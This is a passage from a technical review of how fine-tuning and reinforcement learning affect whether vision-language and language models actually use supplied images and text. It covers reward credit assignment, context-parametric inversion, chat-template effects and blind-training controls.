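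The structure of a vision-language model may make the problem worse. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the loss applies to words, so it can improve the model's internal representation of an image only through the words that attend to it. If the words attend weakly to part of the image, that part gets a weak training signal. A model that makes little use of the image may therefore get little signal to use it more.

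However, gradient starvation does not remove the signal from questions that the text cannot answer. In the example, the 10 questions about doors each still provide half their maximum signal, and only the image can reduce their loss further. Starvation can explain why a model is slow to learn to read images, or learns to read them only for some questions, but not why it would never learn.

Experiments on gradients in vision-language models also give mixed support to the idea that the language part dominates training. If it does, evening out the gradients should help. Naseer, Azhar and Mahapatra (2026), in *Reassessing Global Gradient-Norm Imbalance in BLIP Fine-Tuning Across Physical Domains*, tested this by fine-tuning BLIP, an older captioning model, on underwater, aerial and medical images. Making the visual and language gradients equal in size gave the best result in the study on one dataset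 and the worst among the full fine-tuning methods on another. They measured caption quality rather than how much the model relied on the images, and they did not test methods that adjust the balance during training.

*Decomposed On-Policy Distillation for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) trains one model to imitate another and separates the gradient into a language part and a visual part. The usual update fell about midway between the two, so language did not dominate.

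Sometimes the explanation is simpler. Low-rank adaptation trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Naseer and colleagues found that a widely reused setting for this method added no weights to BLIP's visual part. Correcting the setting improved the captions on all three datasets.

### Rewards for right answers

An outcome reward does not distinguish an answer read from the image from a correct guess. The common way to compare a model's attempts at the same question is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MIRL*, give the usual formula for the advantage of attempt i:

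advantage = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes every word of the attempt more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

Suppose a model attempts a geometry problem five times, earning a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On the first attempt, it reads the diagram and answers correctly. On the second, it guesses correctly. On the third, it reads the diagram properly but makes an arithmetic mistake, and on the last two it guesses wrongly. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean (0.4), divided by the standard deviation (0.49), so both correct attempts get +1.22 and the other three get −0.82. Training therefore reinforces the lucky guess as strongly as the careful reading, and it discourages the proper reading on the third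 attempt. Zhang and colleagues point out that a single reward for the whole response cannot separate errors of perception from errors of reasoning. This is an example of the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which step earned the reward.

Over many attempts, reading the image still comes out ahead if it leads to correct answers more often. But the comparison depends on the group containing both right and wrong answers. If every attempt gets the same reward, every advantage is zero. When each attempt is independently correct with probability p, all G attempts are right with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The probability of a mixed group is therefore

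P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With five attempts at a question, the chance that they don't all get the same reward is 0.94 if the model's chance of answering correctly is p = 0.5, but only 0.23 if p = 0.95. The model therefore learns little from questions it nearly always gets right, including those it can answer from the text. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) describes a training run on geometry problems, with 12 attempts per problem, in which 846 of 2,048 groups of attempts (41%) had no differences in reward.

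Suppose the model in the earlier example ignores the images and guesses whether each door is open. If it guesses each answer equally often, 94% of its groups are mixed, but training reinforces whichever guess matched that image, and the next image may reinforce the opposite. If it guesses "open" 95% of the time, only 23% of its groups are mixed, whether the door is open or closed. If it always guesses "open", it gets no signal from correctness, even though it is wrong half the time.

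Reading the image would raise the model's score on these questions from 50% to 100%. Reinforcement learning can reward this only if the model reads the image in at least some of its attempts. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this limitation, because it supplies the right answer for every example.

The formula gives how often correctness can provide a signal, but format also affects the reward. Under Ye and colleagues' scoring rule, a correct answer in the wrong format scored the same as a wrong answer in the right format. In blind training on a task that required finding a point on a plot, at least 95% of the groups contained only wrong answers at the first training step. Rewards still differed within 61% to 64% of the groups, mostly because some attempts had the right format and others did not. Most of these early updates could therefore teach the model only how to format an answer.

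### Inputs that training never includes

Ahmed and colleagues' second result concerns missing and unrelated images. The loss is an average over the training examples, so if none of them has a missing or unrelated image, the loss doesn't constrain how the model responds to one. Two models with identical training losses could respond differently to a blank image, with one declining to answer and the other describing a tumor.

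To explain why models often describe something, the paper assumes that the model fills in the missing image from the question. Its answer would then be an average over the images that usually accompany such questions:

p(a | q, no image) = Σ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q)

where p̂(v | q) is the model's estimate of how likely image v is for question q, and the sum runs over possible images. If one kind of image is much more likely than the others, the model answers as though it had received that kind.

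This would explain why Gemini 3 Pro reported diseases more often than normal findings when it had no medical image. People tend to collect and ask about medical images that show something unusual, so the most likely image for a question may show disease. But the filling-in step is an assumption about how models generalize, and the proof does not establish it. If the model estimated the images' frequencies correctly, the formula would give exactly p(a | q). A model that answered from the question without representing any image would give the same result, so the answers alone could not show which process produced them. *Mirage Probes* proposes both explanations, false internal images and biases in the text, as hypotheses.

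In one experiment, Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions paired with the right image and a short correct answer. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 56%, but the share of blank or wrong images that it treated as valid evidence rose from 45% to 96%. When they added blank images with instructions to decline, the model stopped treating blank images as evidence but still accepted 92% of wrong images. This fits the claim that training constrains a model's behavior only on the kinds of input it includes.

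The rate may also have risen to 96% simply because the very short target answers taught the model to answer without comment. Telling the original model to answer directly, with no extra training, raised its rate to 90%.

### Does training produce models that ignore their evidence?

The argument so far shows that a model can ignore the evidence without losing much score, but not that models actually do so. Ahmed and colleagues likewise note that their result does not show that training selects a model that ignores the image. Many models clearly do use images, as Lan and colleagues' results on POPE showed. It is hard to tell from a POPE question alone whether the object is present, so a model that ignored the photograph would score much worse.

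If models ignore images when doing so loses them little accuracy, they should answer without the image more often on the kinds of questions where it adds least. Across ten domains, Ahmed and colleagues found a strong negative correlation (−0.87) between how often the five commercial models answered without the image and how much accuracy the image added. But the correlation almost disappeared among multiple-choice questions alone (−0.07) and among open-ended questions alone (−0.05). The overall pattern may therefore come mainly from the question format, since a model can always pick one of the listed options in a multiple-choice question.

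A stronger test changes only the training data. Ye and colleagues trained one version of a model to find points on plots using only the images. They trained another on the same images plus captions from which it could work out the answers without using the images. By the end of training, the version with captions answered 97% to 99% of the training questions correctly. The researchers then tested both versions without captions on more crowded plots. The version trained only on images had improved by 32 percentage points, and the version trained with captions by 12. The captions removed most of the improvement, but the model still learned something from the images.

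## Why can instruction tuning weaken reliance on supplied text?

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal and colleagues found that instruction tuning first made their models more likely to follow supplied passages, then less likely, even though the models' scores on standard benchmarks kept rising. They call this rise and fall context-parametric inversion. The decline is unexpected because many instruction-tuning examples include a passage, which should teach a model to use the text it receives.

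### The rise and fall

The researchers fine-tuned three open models from 2023 (Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B) on the public instruction datasets TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca. Every 50 training steps, they tested how often each model followed a text that contradicted something it had probably memorized. One test set contains biographies of real people with details swapped, so that Enrico Fermi paints the Mona Lisa. Another contains 400 questions about invented world events, such as an earthquake in 2030 that makes Afghanistan move its capital from Kabul to Herat. In the last, the model has to give a familiar saying the wrong ending, such as completing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of "fonder".

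As Llama2-7B trained on TULU, the rate at which it followed the supplied text rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to 35%. On the invented world events alone, the rate rose from 40% to almost 90% before it began to fall. The model's average score on four standard benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge, science questions and reading comprehension, kept rising long after the overall rate peaked. Telling the model to answer only from the supplied text did not prevent the fall.

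The final 35% is still slightly higher than the initial 30%. Someone who compared the model only before and after fine-tuning would see a small improvement and miss that it had followed the text far more often partway through. A pretrained model often continues a text instead of answering the question in it, so some of the early rise may simply come from learning to answer questions.

### Explanations that the experiments ruled out

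Overfitting, in which a model memorizes examples it sees repeatedly, probably doesn't explain the decline, because reliance on the text often peaked well before the model had seen every example once. The rising benchmark scores rule out a general loss of ability.

Fine-tuning made Llama2-7B more inclined to answer from memory even about facts that did not appear in the fine-tuning data. To test whether fine-tuning had strengthened the model's memory of the tested facts, the researchers removed the Alpaca examples that mention a country or a capital city, about 5% of the total, and trained the model on the rest. They then tested it on passages that gave false capitals, such as Lyon for France. Its reliance on the passages still rose and then fell during fine-tuning.

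A third possible cause, that too few examples came with context, does not fully explain the pattern either. Only about 30% of the Alpaca examples include context, and many of the others only require recall. But Llama2-7B showed the same rise and fall when it trained on that 30% alone, and even when it trained on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which every passage contains the answer word for word.

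When a SQuAD passage states a fact that the model already knows, the model can lower the loss either by copying the fact or by recalling it. This could explain the SQuAD result, which seems strange because copying from the passage is always a good strategy on that dataset.

### Context-critical examples

Goyal and colleagues therefore divide the examples that have a context into two kinds. An example is context-critical if the model can neither produce the answer from its stored knowledge nor work it out from the first part of the answer. The rest are non-context-critical. To measure this, the researchers hide the context and calculate the perplexity of the sample answer. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it is high when the model assigns the text a low probability. The higher the answer's perplexity, the more the example depends on its context.

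The first part of an answer matters because, in supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each word of the sample answer after seeing the correct words before it. Suppose the model is asked to list the five top scorers from a given country, and the context names the country. The model needs the context to predict the first player. That player's name then reveals the country, so the model can complete the list from memory. Most of the loss on this example therefore doesn't depend on whether the model read the context.

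Whether an example is context-critical also depends on the model. A passage about an obscure footballer may be essential to a small model and redundant for a larger one that has memorized more.

To test whether the redundant examples caused the fall, the researchers removed the 25% of Alpaca examples whose answers had the lowest perplexity without context. Llama2-7B's reliance on the text then barely declined. The same filter on SQuAD eliminated the decline. The smaller dataset is unlikely to be the reason, because reliance still fell when the researchers trained on only the examples with context, which cut Alpaca by about 70%. This is the strongest evidence in the paper because the researchers changed the training data and observed the effect. However, it comes from one model, and the filtered data produced lower benchmark scores than the full set. The filter is also hard to apply to datasets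 that do not separate the context from the question.

### Why the redundant examples take over

Filtering shows which examples matter but not why their effect appears late. To explain the timing, Goyal and colleagues analyze a much simpler model with a single layer of attention. Attention lets a language model draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. It assigns each token a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

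The simple model receives three tokens: a context, a subject and a relation. In "Bangkok, Thailand, capital", the context gives the answer and the other two tokens ask the question. Each token raises or lowers the score of each possible answer, in proportion to its attention weight. The analysis assumes that the relation has no weight at the start, so the score of the right answer is

score = α × c + (1 − α) × s

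Here α is the attention on the context, while c and s measure how strongly the context and the subject favor the right answer. Pretraining has linked Thailand to Bangkok, so s is large. For a country the model has never seen, s is close to zero.

In simplified form, each example pushes attention toward the context by

push = α(1 − α) × (1 − p) × (c − s)

where p is the probability of the right answer. As in gradient starvation, the term 1 − p makes the examples that the model gets badly wrong push hardest. The term c − s determines the direction. It is positive for the unknown country, so that example moves attention to the context. It is negative for Thailand, because the stored link to Bangkok is stronger than the context's support for it. The Thailand example therefore moves attention away from the context, even though the context states the correct answer.

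Suppose that c is 3 in both examples, s is 7 for Thailand and 0 for an invented country, and there are 100 wrong answers that each score 0. The pushes then depend on attention as follows:

| Attention on context | Invented country: probability of right answer | Invented country: push | Thailand: probability of right answer | Thailand: push | Sum of pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | +0.72 | 60% | −0.40 | +0.32 |
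| 90% | 13% | +0.24 | 23% | −0.28 | −0.04 |

At 50%, the model does much worse on the invented country, so that example dominates and attention moves to the context. By 90%, the model has improved on the invented country but become worse on Thailand, because the score now depends little on the stored link. The Thailand example then has the stronger effect, and attention starts to move back to the subject.

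The same model can be given a false context that names Chiang Mai as Thailand's capital. Counting only the probability on Chiang Mai and Bangkok, Chiang Mai gets 12% when attention on the context is 50%, and 88% when it is 90%. The two pushes cancel when attention is just under 80%, where Chiang Mai gets about 70%. The model has therefore moved from relying on memory to relying on the context, and then part of the way back toward memory.

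The example also shows a weakness in the explanation. Attention falls in the example only if the first training step is large enough to overshoot the balance point. With small steps, it would climb to just under 80% and stay there. The proof covers two training steps and shows that the second reverses the first for at least one learning rate.

Another result in the paper suggests how attention to the context could fall without overshooting. The proof of the reversal assumes that only the attention weights change. If training can also change what each token contributes to the scores, the model starts to memorize the facts in the context-critical examples. Once the invented country's token supports its capital as strongly as the context does, c − s is zero, so the example becomes redundant and no longer holds attention on the context. Recall questions with no context also push attention toward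 the subject.

In Llama2-7B, average attention to the context rose and then fell during training on Alpaca. The researchers do not claim that the shift in attention caused the change in the model's answers, because information in a deep network can also reach the answer indirectly, through other tokens.

The main experiments used 2023 models with about seven billion parameters. The paper's only evidence about later systems is isolated cases in which ChatGPT answered from memory despite an instruction to use the supplied article. The tests also used false or unusual texts, so the drop does not show that the models became worse at reading accurate documents.

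### The chat template

Instruction tuning can also make a model worse at finding information in supplied text when that information does not conflict with its memory. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the chat template, the markers that show which parts of a conversation come from the user and which from the assistant. Pretraining text rarely contains these markers, so the model learns most of what they mean during fine-tuning.

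The researchers hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park inside a long, irrelevant text and checked whether the model could retrieve it. They ran 400 of these tests on each of eight open models from five families, varying the length of the text and the position of the sentence. Most of the instruction-tuned versions made more errors than the pretrained versions they came from. When the researchers removed the template from the prompt, the errors fell, in some cases below those of the pretrained version. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, reproduced 92.1% of the sentence's keywords with the template and 95.8% without it. For the 7B version, the figures were 99.2% and 99.8%. These differences are small, but they show that the template partly suppressed an ability the models had kept.

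To find out how, Wang and colleagues looked at attention in a middle layer. Adding the template reduced attention to the user's text and increased attention to the opening words of the assistant's reply. This happened in every model, including some that retrieved the sentence perfectly at the lengths in question, so the shift does not always cause errors.

The researchers then scaled down the attention on everything except the user's text. This raised Llama-2-13B-Chat's score from 92.1% to 93.8%, closing a little under half of the gap. They had chosen the strength of the adjustment using the same test, which may have inflated the gain. On DROP, a benchmark that requires counting or arithmetic with facts from a passage, the adjustment slightly lowered the scores of both models they tried. Attention to the user's text therefore seems to be only part of the explanation.

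The paper attributes the bias to training examples whose answers depend little on what the user wrote. To find the examples whose answers do depend on it, the researchers measured the attention from each sample answer to the user's messages in a small fine-tuned model. With their cutoff, only 10% of the instructions in the ShareGPT dataset counted as context-dependent, compared with 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM. The measure is rough because it includes attention to the question as well as to any passage.

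Their remedy keeps all the examples but adds a special token to the context-dependent ones. The model can then learn to link that token to close attention to the user's text, and users can add it to a request when they want that behavior. The researchers compared this with ordinary fine-tuning for three pretrained models on each of the three datasets. Scores on SQuAD rose in all nine comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points. In the retrieval test, Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT gained the most, rising from 34% to 70%.

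The published abstract states that the method does not compromise general instruction following, but ratings on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades replies to varied requests, fell in three of the nine comparisons. In one of them, the same Llama-2-7B model dropped from 6.5 to 5.7. The paper acknowledges that the token may also come to stand for other features of the examples that carry it, such as their style, especially when there are few such examples.

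### Where the two explanations agree and compete

Both papers attribute the problem to training examples that a model can answer without the supplied text, and both find that attention moves away from that text. They disagree about what the model learns from these examples. Goyal and colleagues, whose simple model has no roles or template, argue that it learns to give the subject of a question more weight than the context. Wang and colleagues argue that it learns to give less weight to whatever the template marks as the user's.

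The experiments cannot settle which explanation is right, because they measure different things. Goyal and colleagues used a template in all their tests of fine-tuned models, so their results don't show whether the fall would have disappeared without one. Wang and colleagues compared only finished models, so they could not have seen an early rise. The sentence they hid in the text also did not conflict with anything the model had memorized. A direct test would give the false passages to the same model throughout training, with and without the template. If the fall appeared only with the template, it would be a learned response to roles. The explanations could both be partly right, since the template marks the situation in which the model practiced answering from memory.

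Studies of attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own attention weights, suggest that fine-tuning leaves the ability to use the context in place. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Largely the same heads determined whether the model followed the context or its memory in both versions. Suppressing the five heads that most strongly promoted following the context made the pretrained models follow it 31 to 83 percentage points less often, while suppressing random heads in the later layers had almost no effect. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) further trained an instruction-tuned Qwen model in several ways. In each version they examined, at least seven of the eight most important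 heads were the same as before. Fine-tuning seems mostly to change how strongly these heads act.

### Newer models

*Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein, 2026) came closest to repeating the original experiment on a newer model. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, and tested it during training on questions that included some from Goyal and colleagues. Its accuracy on false contexts stayed at roughly 80% to 90%, with no clear inversion. However, accuracy could still have fallen by several points within that range, and a one-billion-parameter model may have fewer memorized facts to fall back on than a seven-billion-parameter one.

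During supervised fine-tuning, the model increasingly favored short, fluent passages that shared words with the question. This did not improve its average accuracy. Average accuracy can therefore stay level while a model becomes less reliable on long or awkwardly written documents.

Most other recent studies compare only the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of a model. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on false statements like those a user might make. The instruction-tuned versions mostly accepted these statements less often than the pretrained ones, but Qwen3-8B accepted them 18.1% more often after tuning. This fits Qwen3's results in the capital-city test by Fouilhé and colleagues. Pandere and colleagues found that acceptance dropped sharply for false claims stated on their own, but little or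 not at all when the same claim appeared in a coherent passage. All these comparisons could miss a rise and fall in reliance on supplied text during training.

Further training on ordinary questions does not always reduce reliance on the context. Gupta and Gupta fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on question-answering examples without knowledge conflicts, then tested it on 1,089 facts it had known at the start, each with a false context. Among answers that matched either the context or memory, 58.3% followed the context, up from 55.8% before fine-tuning. The increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a decline. However, the model had already been instruction-tuned, so a decline could have happened earlier. The content of the training data also matters. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) studies the opposite shift, in which informative context during training moves a model from relying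 on stored knowledge toward relying on context.

*Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* provides the best recent evidence for the role of redundant examples. It fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen3-4B to answer questions about scientific papers, then tested it on minimal pairs, each an original paper and an edited copy. The last column below shows how often a model that was right about the original paper gave the same answer for the edited copy.

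| Training | Correct on original | Correct on edited copy | Kept the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| Sample answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% |
| Sample reasoning and answers | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |

In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that a larger model gives each word. Ordinary fine-tuning on answers had only a small effect, so these results do not show that all instruction tuning causes a large drop. But each method that raised accuracy on the original papers also lowered it on the edited copies.

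Before training, the researchers had also measured how strongly the model favored each original answer when it was not given the paper. Distillation made the model keep the original answer about 5 percentage points more often where this preference was weakest and about 20 points more often where it was strongest. This is consistent with redundant examples strengthening answers that the model already favors.

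## Does training on image questions teach models to look?

Training on image questions can teach models to look, but less than their rising scores suggest. Several research groups have found that models get better at these questions even when every image in their training is blank. In this control experiment, called blind training, researchers train two copies of a model on the same questions, with the same rewards and number of steps, but blank out or remove the images for one copy. They then test both copies with real images. Any improvement in the blind copy came from the questions and rewards alone.

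### Blind gains on geometry problems

Ye and colleagues ran this control on Geometry3K, a public set of geometry problems with diagrams. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 100 steps of reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, then tested it on 601 new problems. Before training, the model solved 17.5% of these with the diagrams and 6.8% without them. The table shows the gains in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

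| Training material | Gain when tested with diagrams | Gain when tested without diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Real diagrams | 23.8 | 3.6 |
| Captions describing the diagrams | 17.1 | 3.7 |
| No image | 13.7 | 4.4 |
| Gray canvas | 12.5 | 3.2 |

Training on gray canvases produced just over half the gain of training on real diagrams. But the gray-trained model needed diagrams at test time. Its gain fell from 12.5 points to 3.2 without them, and to 1.4 when gray canvases replaced them.

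The model could use diagrams at test time without having trained on them because it could already read them to some extent. Suppose it can read from a diagram that two sides of a right triangle measure 5 and 12, but often makes a mistake when it calculates the third. Practice at calculation will help it solve such problems, even if the practice problems have no diagrams. But better calculation won't help if the model can't read the two lengths.

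A blind model also needs some correct answers to learn from. In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B with blank images. It got 7.6% of its Geometry3K answers correct before training and 10.4% after. They propose that some of the correct attempts contain sound reasoning about the text, which the reward then reinforces.

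Some of the gain from training on gray images could come from learning to write answers in a form the scoring program can read. Before training, the program could not find an answer in 104 of the small model's 601 responses. But on the other 497 problems, training on gray images still produced 51% of the gain from training on real diagrams, so formatting explains only part of the improvement.

The other half of the gain may not have come from learning to see, either. Many geometry problems are unsolvable without the diagram, so a model trained without images gets fewer correct answers to learn from, whatever skill it is practicing. Captions supplied some of the missing information in words and raised the gain to 17.1 points, without giving the model any practice at reading diagrams.

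Zhang and colleagues had found much the same six months earlier. They also trained on Geometry3K but tested on four other mathematics benchmarks. The 3B model's average score rose from 39.7% to 44.7% with real diagrams and to 42.3% with blank ones, so training with blank diagrams produced about half the gain. The 7B model's average rose from 50.9% to 53.5% with real diagrams and to 53.2% with blank ones, so blank diagrams produced about 86% of the gain. Ye and colleagues estimated the 7B share at 78%, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 92%, based on one run of each kind.

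The 7B model scored 54.2% after training with randomly chosen diagrams, 0.7 points higher than after training with the right ones. That difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the right diagrams helped. Even so, the models that Zhang and colleagues had trained on real or blank diagrams scored an average of 17 to 23 points lower when tested with blank images.

Mistral saw a similar effect when it developed its own reasoning models. *Magistral* (2025) reports that the company took models that could read images and trained them with reinforcement learning on text alone. The score on one version of MMMU-Pro rose by 12 points to 52.1%, although Mistral had expected scores on image questions to fall. The largest improvements were on science questions that require reasoning in words.

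### Reading a value and finding a point

A geometry score depends on both seeing and calculating. To measure seeing more directly, Ye and colleagues used plots and charts from which the model only has to report a value, and they varied how much help it gets. In "cued readout", a marker shows the model where to read the value. In "find-and-bind", the question names a point, such as K8, and the model has to find the label and read the coordinate. In "discovery", the question gives only a relation, such as "the lowest point", so the model must also work out which point that is.

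The researchers tested the 3B model with minimal pairs on three tasks, and geometry training with real diagrams clearly helped with only one of them. Pair accuracy on marked values rose from 32.0% by 14.3 points after training with real diagrams, but it also rose by 13.8 points after training on gray canvases, so the diagrams contributed almost nothing to the gain. Pair accuracy on named points started at 45.5%. It rose by 1.8 points with real diagrams, too little to count as a change under the criterion the researchers had set in advance, and fell by 2.8 points with gray canvases. On the third task, looking up values in tables by their headers, pair accuracy was already high at 86.7% and rose by about 2 points with either kind of training.

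To study discovery, the researchers trained the small model on ViRL39K, a broader public collection of image questions. Accuracy on plots with 8, 12 or 20 points rose by 5 to 9 percentage points after training with real images and by 4 to 7 after training with gray ones. The vision encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into numbers, stayed fixed in all these runs, so training could change only how the language part used those numbers.

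The 7B model gives the best evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to look. After training on Geometry3K with real diagrams, its pair accuracy on named points rose by 3.5 percentage points from 76.8%, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 5.8. It rose by 3.8 percentage points on a second, freshly generated set of plots. Gray training raised the two scores by only 1.2 and 1.3 percentage points, which could be chance. The advantage of real diagrams is small and is based on one run of each kind. Neither version got better at discovery on 20-point plots, where accuracy went from 47% to 46%.

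Geometry3K and ViRL39K were not designed to teach this skill. A later section describes plots that were, and the much larger gains they produced.

### Losing the ability to find a point

Longer training with real images can even make a model worse at finding things. Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model for 400 steps on Geometry3K, in two separate runs.

| Training step | Geometry problems solved (two runs) | Named-point pairs solved (two runs) |
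|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 43.1%, 42.8% | 47.7%, 46.5% |
| 200 | 48.3%, 49.6% | 45.0%, 44.7% |
| 400 | 43.6%, 45.3% | 40.7%, 41.3% |

After training, the model solved more than twice as many geometry problems as before, but it was worse at finding a named point. The researchers call this "grounding corrosion". The geometry scores alone would not have revealed the decline.

The table also suggests that developers could easily avoid most of the damage by stopping training earlier. Geometry scores peaked at step 200 and then fell by 4 to 5 points. A developer who kept the version with the best geometry score would have stopped there, when the named-point score was less than one point below its starting value. Some of the later loss may therefore be a general effect of training for too long.

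The cause is also uncertain. Besides differing in length, these runs trained the vision encoder as well as the language part, used more of the geometry problems, and rewarded the format of answers as well as their correctness. Any of these changes could have contributed, and there was no blind run of the same length for comparison.

Shorter blind runs show that a model can lose this ability for reasons unrelated to the training images. Three 3B models trained on gray canvases each failed 45 to 51 named-point pairs that the original model had solved. All three failed 39 of the same pairs and nearly always gave the same wrong answers. Models trained with real diagrams repeated many of these errors.

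The most common error was answering 1 when the right answer was −1. One possible explanation is that geometry problems mostly ask for lengths and angles, so the training may have discouraged negative answers. But the researchers note that many of the wrong answers also fit a different pattern, in which the model gives the next whole number up, skipping zero.

### The same physics in words and pictures

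If training on images teaches models to read them, it should help most when the information is in the picture. *SeePhys Pro* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,000 physics problems, each written in four versions that keep the same physics and answer. For a circuit problem, the first version describes the wiring and gives every voltage in text. The second shows the wiring in a diagram but leaves the voltages in the text. The third puts the voltages on the diagram too. The fourth is a single image that contains the diagram and the whole question in handwriting.

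The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B on about 8,000 other physics problems that GPT-5-mini had judged to require their images. They trained a second copy on the same problems with every image replaced by a black one, then tested both copies with the real images.

| | Text only | Fully drawn | Gap in points | Drawn score ÷ text score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9% | 6.4% | 3.5 | 0.65 |
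| Trained with real images | 18.3% | 10.8% | 7.5 | 0.59 |
| Trained with black images | 20.9% | 13.0% | 7.9 | 0.62 |

The blind copy did better on both versions, even though the drawn version puts everything in the image. Xiang and colleagues point out that the gap between the two versions widened, from 3.5 points to 7.5 and 7.9.

The wider gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because both scores had roughly doubled. If the drawn score had stayed at the same fraction of the text score, the gaps would have been 6.5 and 7.4 points, which leaves only 1.0 and 0.5 points unexplained, or ten problems at most. The results therefore do not show that training made the model worse at reading drawings relative to text. But if training with real images had taught the model to look, we would expect its drawn score to have improved relative to its text score, and it did not.

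The researchers ran three further experiments to find out where the blind gains come from. In one, they deleted part of the training text as well as the images. The blind copy still gained up to 26.6 points on the mathematics benchmark MathVerse when a quarter of the text was gone, but almost nothing when all of it was. The blind gains therefore depend on the text, but this result doesn't show what the model learns from it. The model could be learning the question writers' habits, such as which answers tend to be right, or just practicing mathematics. Deleting the answer options noticeably reduced the gains in mathematics, but no single kind of text accounted for the gains in physics.

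Another experiment varied the share of black training images from 10% to 90%. The early gains stayed positive and did not rise or fall steadily with that share, so black images do not seem to have a special effect.

The last experiment tested whether the models had only learned the answer format. After Qwen2.5-VL-7B was earning 90% of the format reward, its score on MMK12, a set of school mathematics questions, rose by another 21.2 points with real images and 19.1 with black ones. On MathVerse, it rose by another 9.6 points with real images and 3.9 with black ones. Learning the format therefore can't explain all of the gains, and on MathVerse real images made a substantial difference. For the main comparisons on other benchmarks, the researchers report each model's highest score during training, which makes all the gains look somewhat larger.

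Real images also clearly helped Qwen3-VL-4B on two other tests, PhyX and OlympiadBench. Such differences may partly reflect how well a model already reasons in words. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) compared models' accuracy on diagrams with their accuracy on written descriptions of the same information. When a model had already had strong fine-tuning on text, reinforcement learning with images mainly improved its perception. Without that preparation, it modestly improved both perception and reasoning. This suggests that blind gains are large when a model still has much to learn about reasoning, although the study had no blind control.

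### Longer reasoning and attention to the image

Reinforcement learning often teaches models to write long reasoning before they answer, and the long reasoning may itself draw their attention away from the image. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. On five visual perception benchmarks, the reasoning models did worse and invented more details. They also gave less attention to the image, and this attention fell further as their reasoning got longer.

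But shorter reasoning was not always better. When the researchers varied its length, accuracy rose and then fell, peaking earlier on perception questions than on mathematics questions. Leaving the reasoning empty lowered scores on both. The researchers call their conclusions observational because all the models came from one family and they did not retrain any to isolate a cause.

Later work has confirmed the fall in attention. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found that attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined on all four benchmarks it used. Part of this decline is arithmetic, as *Look on Demand* (2026) explains. Attention weights add up to 1, so each new token of reasoning takes a share from the rest. Suppose an image takes up 1,000 tokens, the question takes up 100, and each token gets equal attention. After 900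 tokens of reasoning, the image's share falls from 91% to 50%, even though the model still gives every token equal attention.

*Don't Blink* (2026) argues that the decline is not harmless. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, attention to the part of the image containing the relevant evidence also fell, so the models were probably not just narrowing their attention to the right place. However, the extra text would also reduce that part's share of attention, so the finding does not rule out simple dilution.

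Attention is also an imperfect measure of whether a model uses the image. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that models often attended to the right part of an image and still answered wrongly. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) estimated that in 70% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors on questions about the color, material and shape of objects, the model had encoded enough information to answer correctly. Increasing attention to the object corrected these errors at twice the rate of other errors, so attention has some effect on the answer.

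A more direct test is to change the image partway through the reasoning. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) removed the image at different stages. Removing it midway lowered accuracy on a set of hard mathematics questions only slightly, from 43.1% to 40.9%, according to figures that *GeoReason* (2026) quotes. *ReMAP* (2026) kept the written reasoning fixed and replaced the image with a blank or scrambled one. This changed the model's choice of word less often later in the reasoning.

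The model could have used the image and still produced either result. It may have written down the details it needed early in its reasoning, as a student copies measurements from a diagram, and then worked only from those notes. A copying mistake could then go unnoticed, because the later reasoning doesn't depend on the image.

*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice such mistakes. The researchers let a model reason about one image, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", and swapped in a similar image with a different right answer. The largest model, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, scored 88.8% when it saw the new image from the start but only 34.1% after a swap, when it mostly continued as though the first image were still there.

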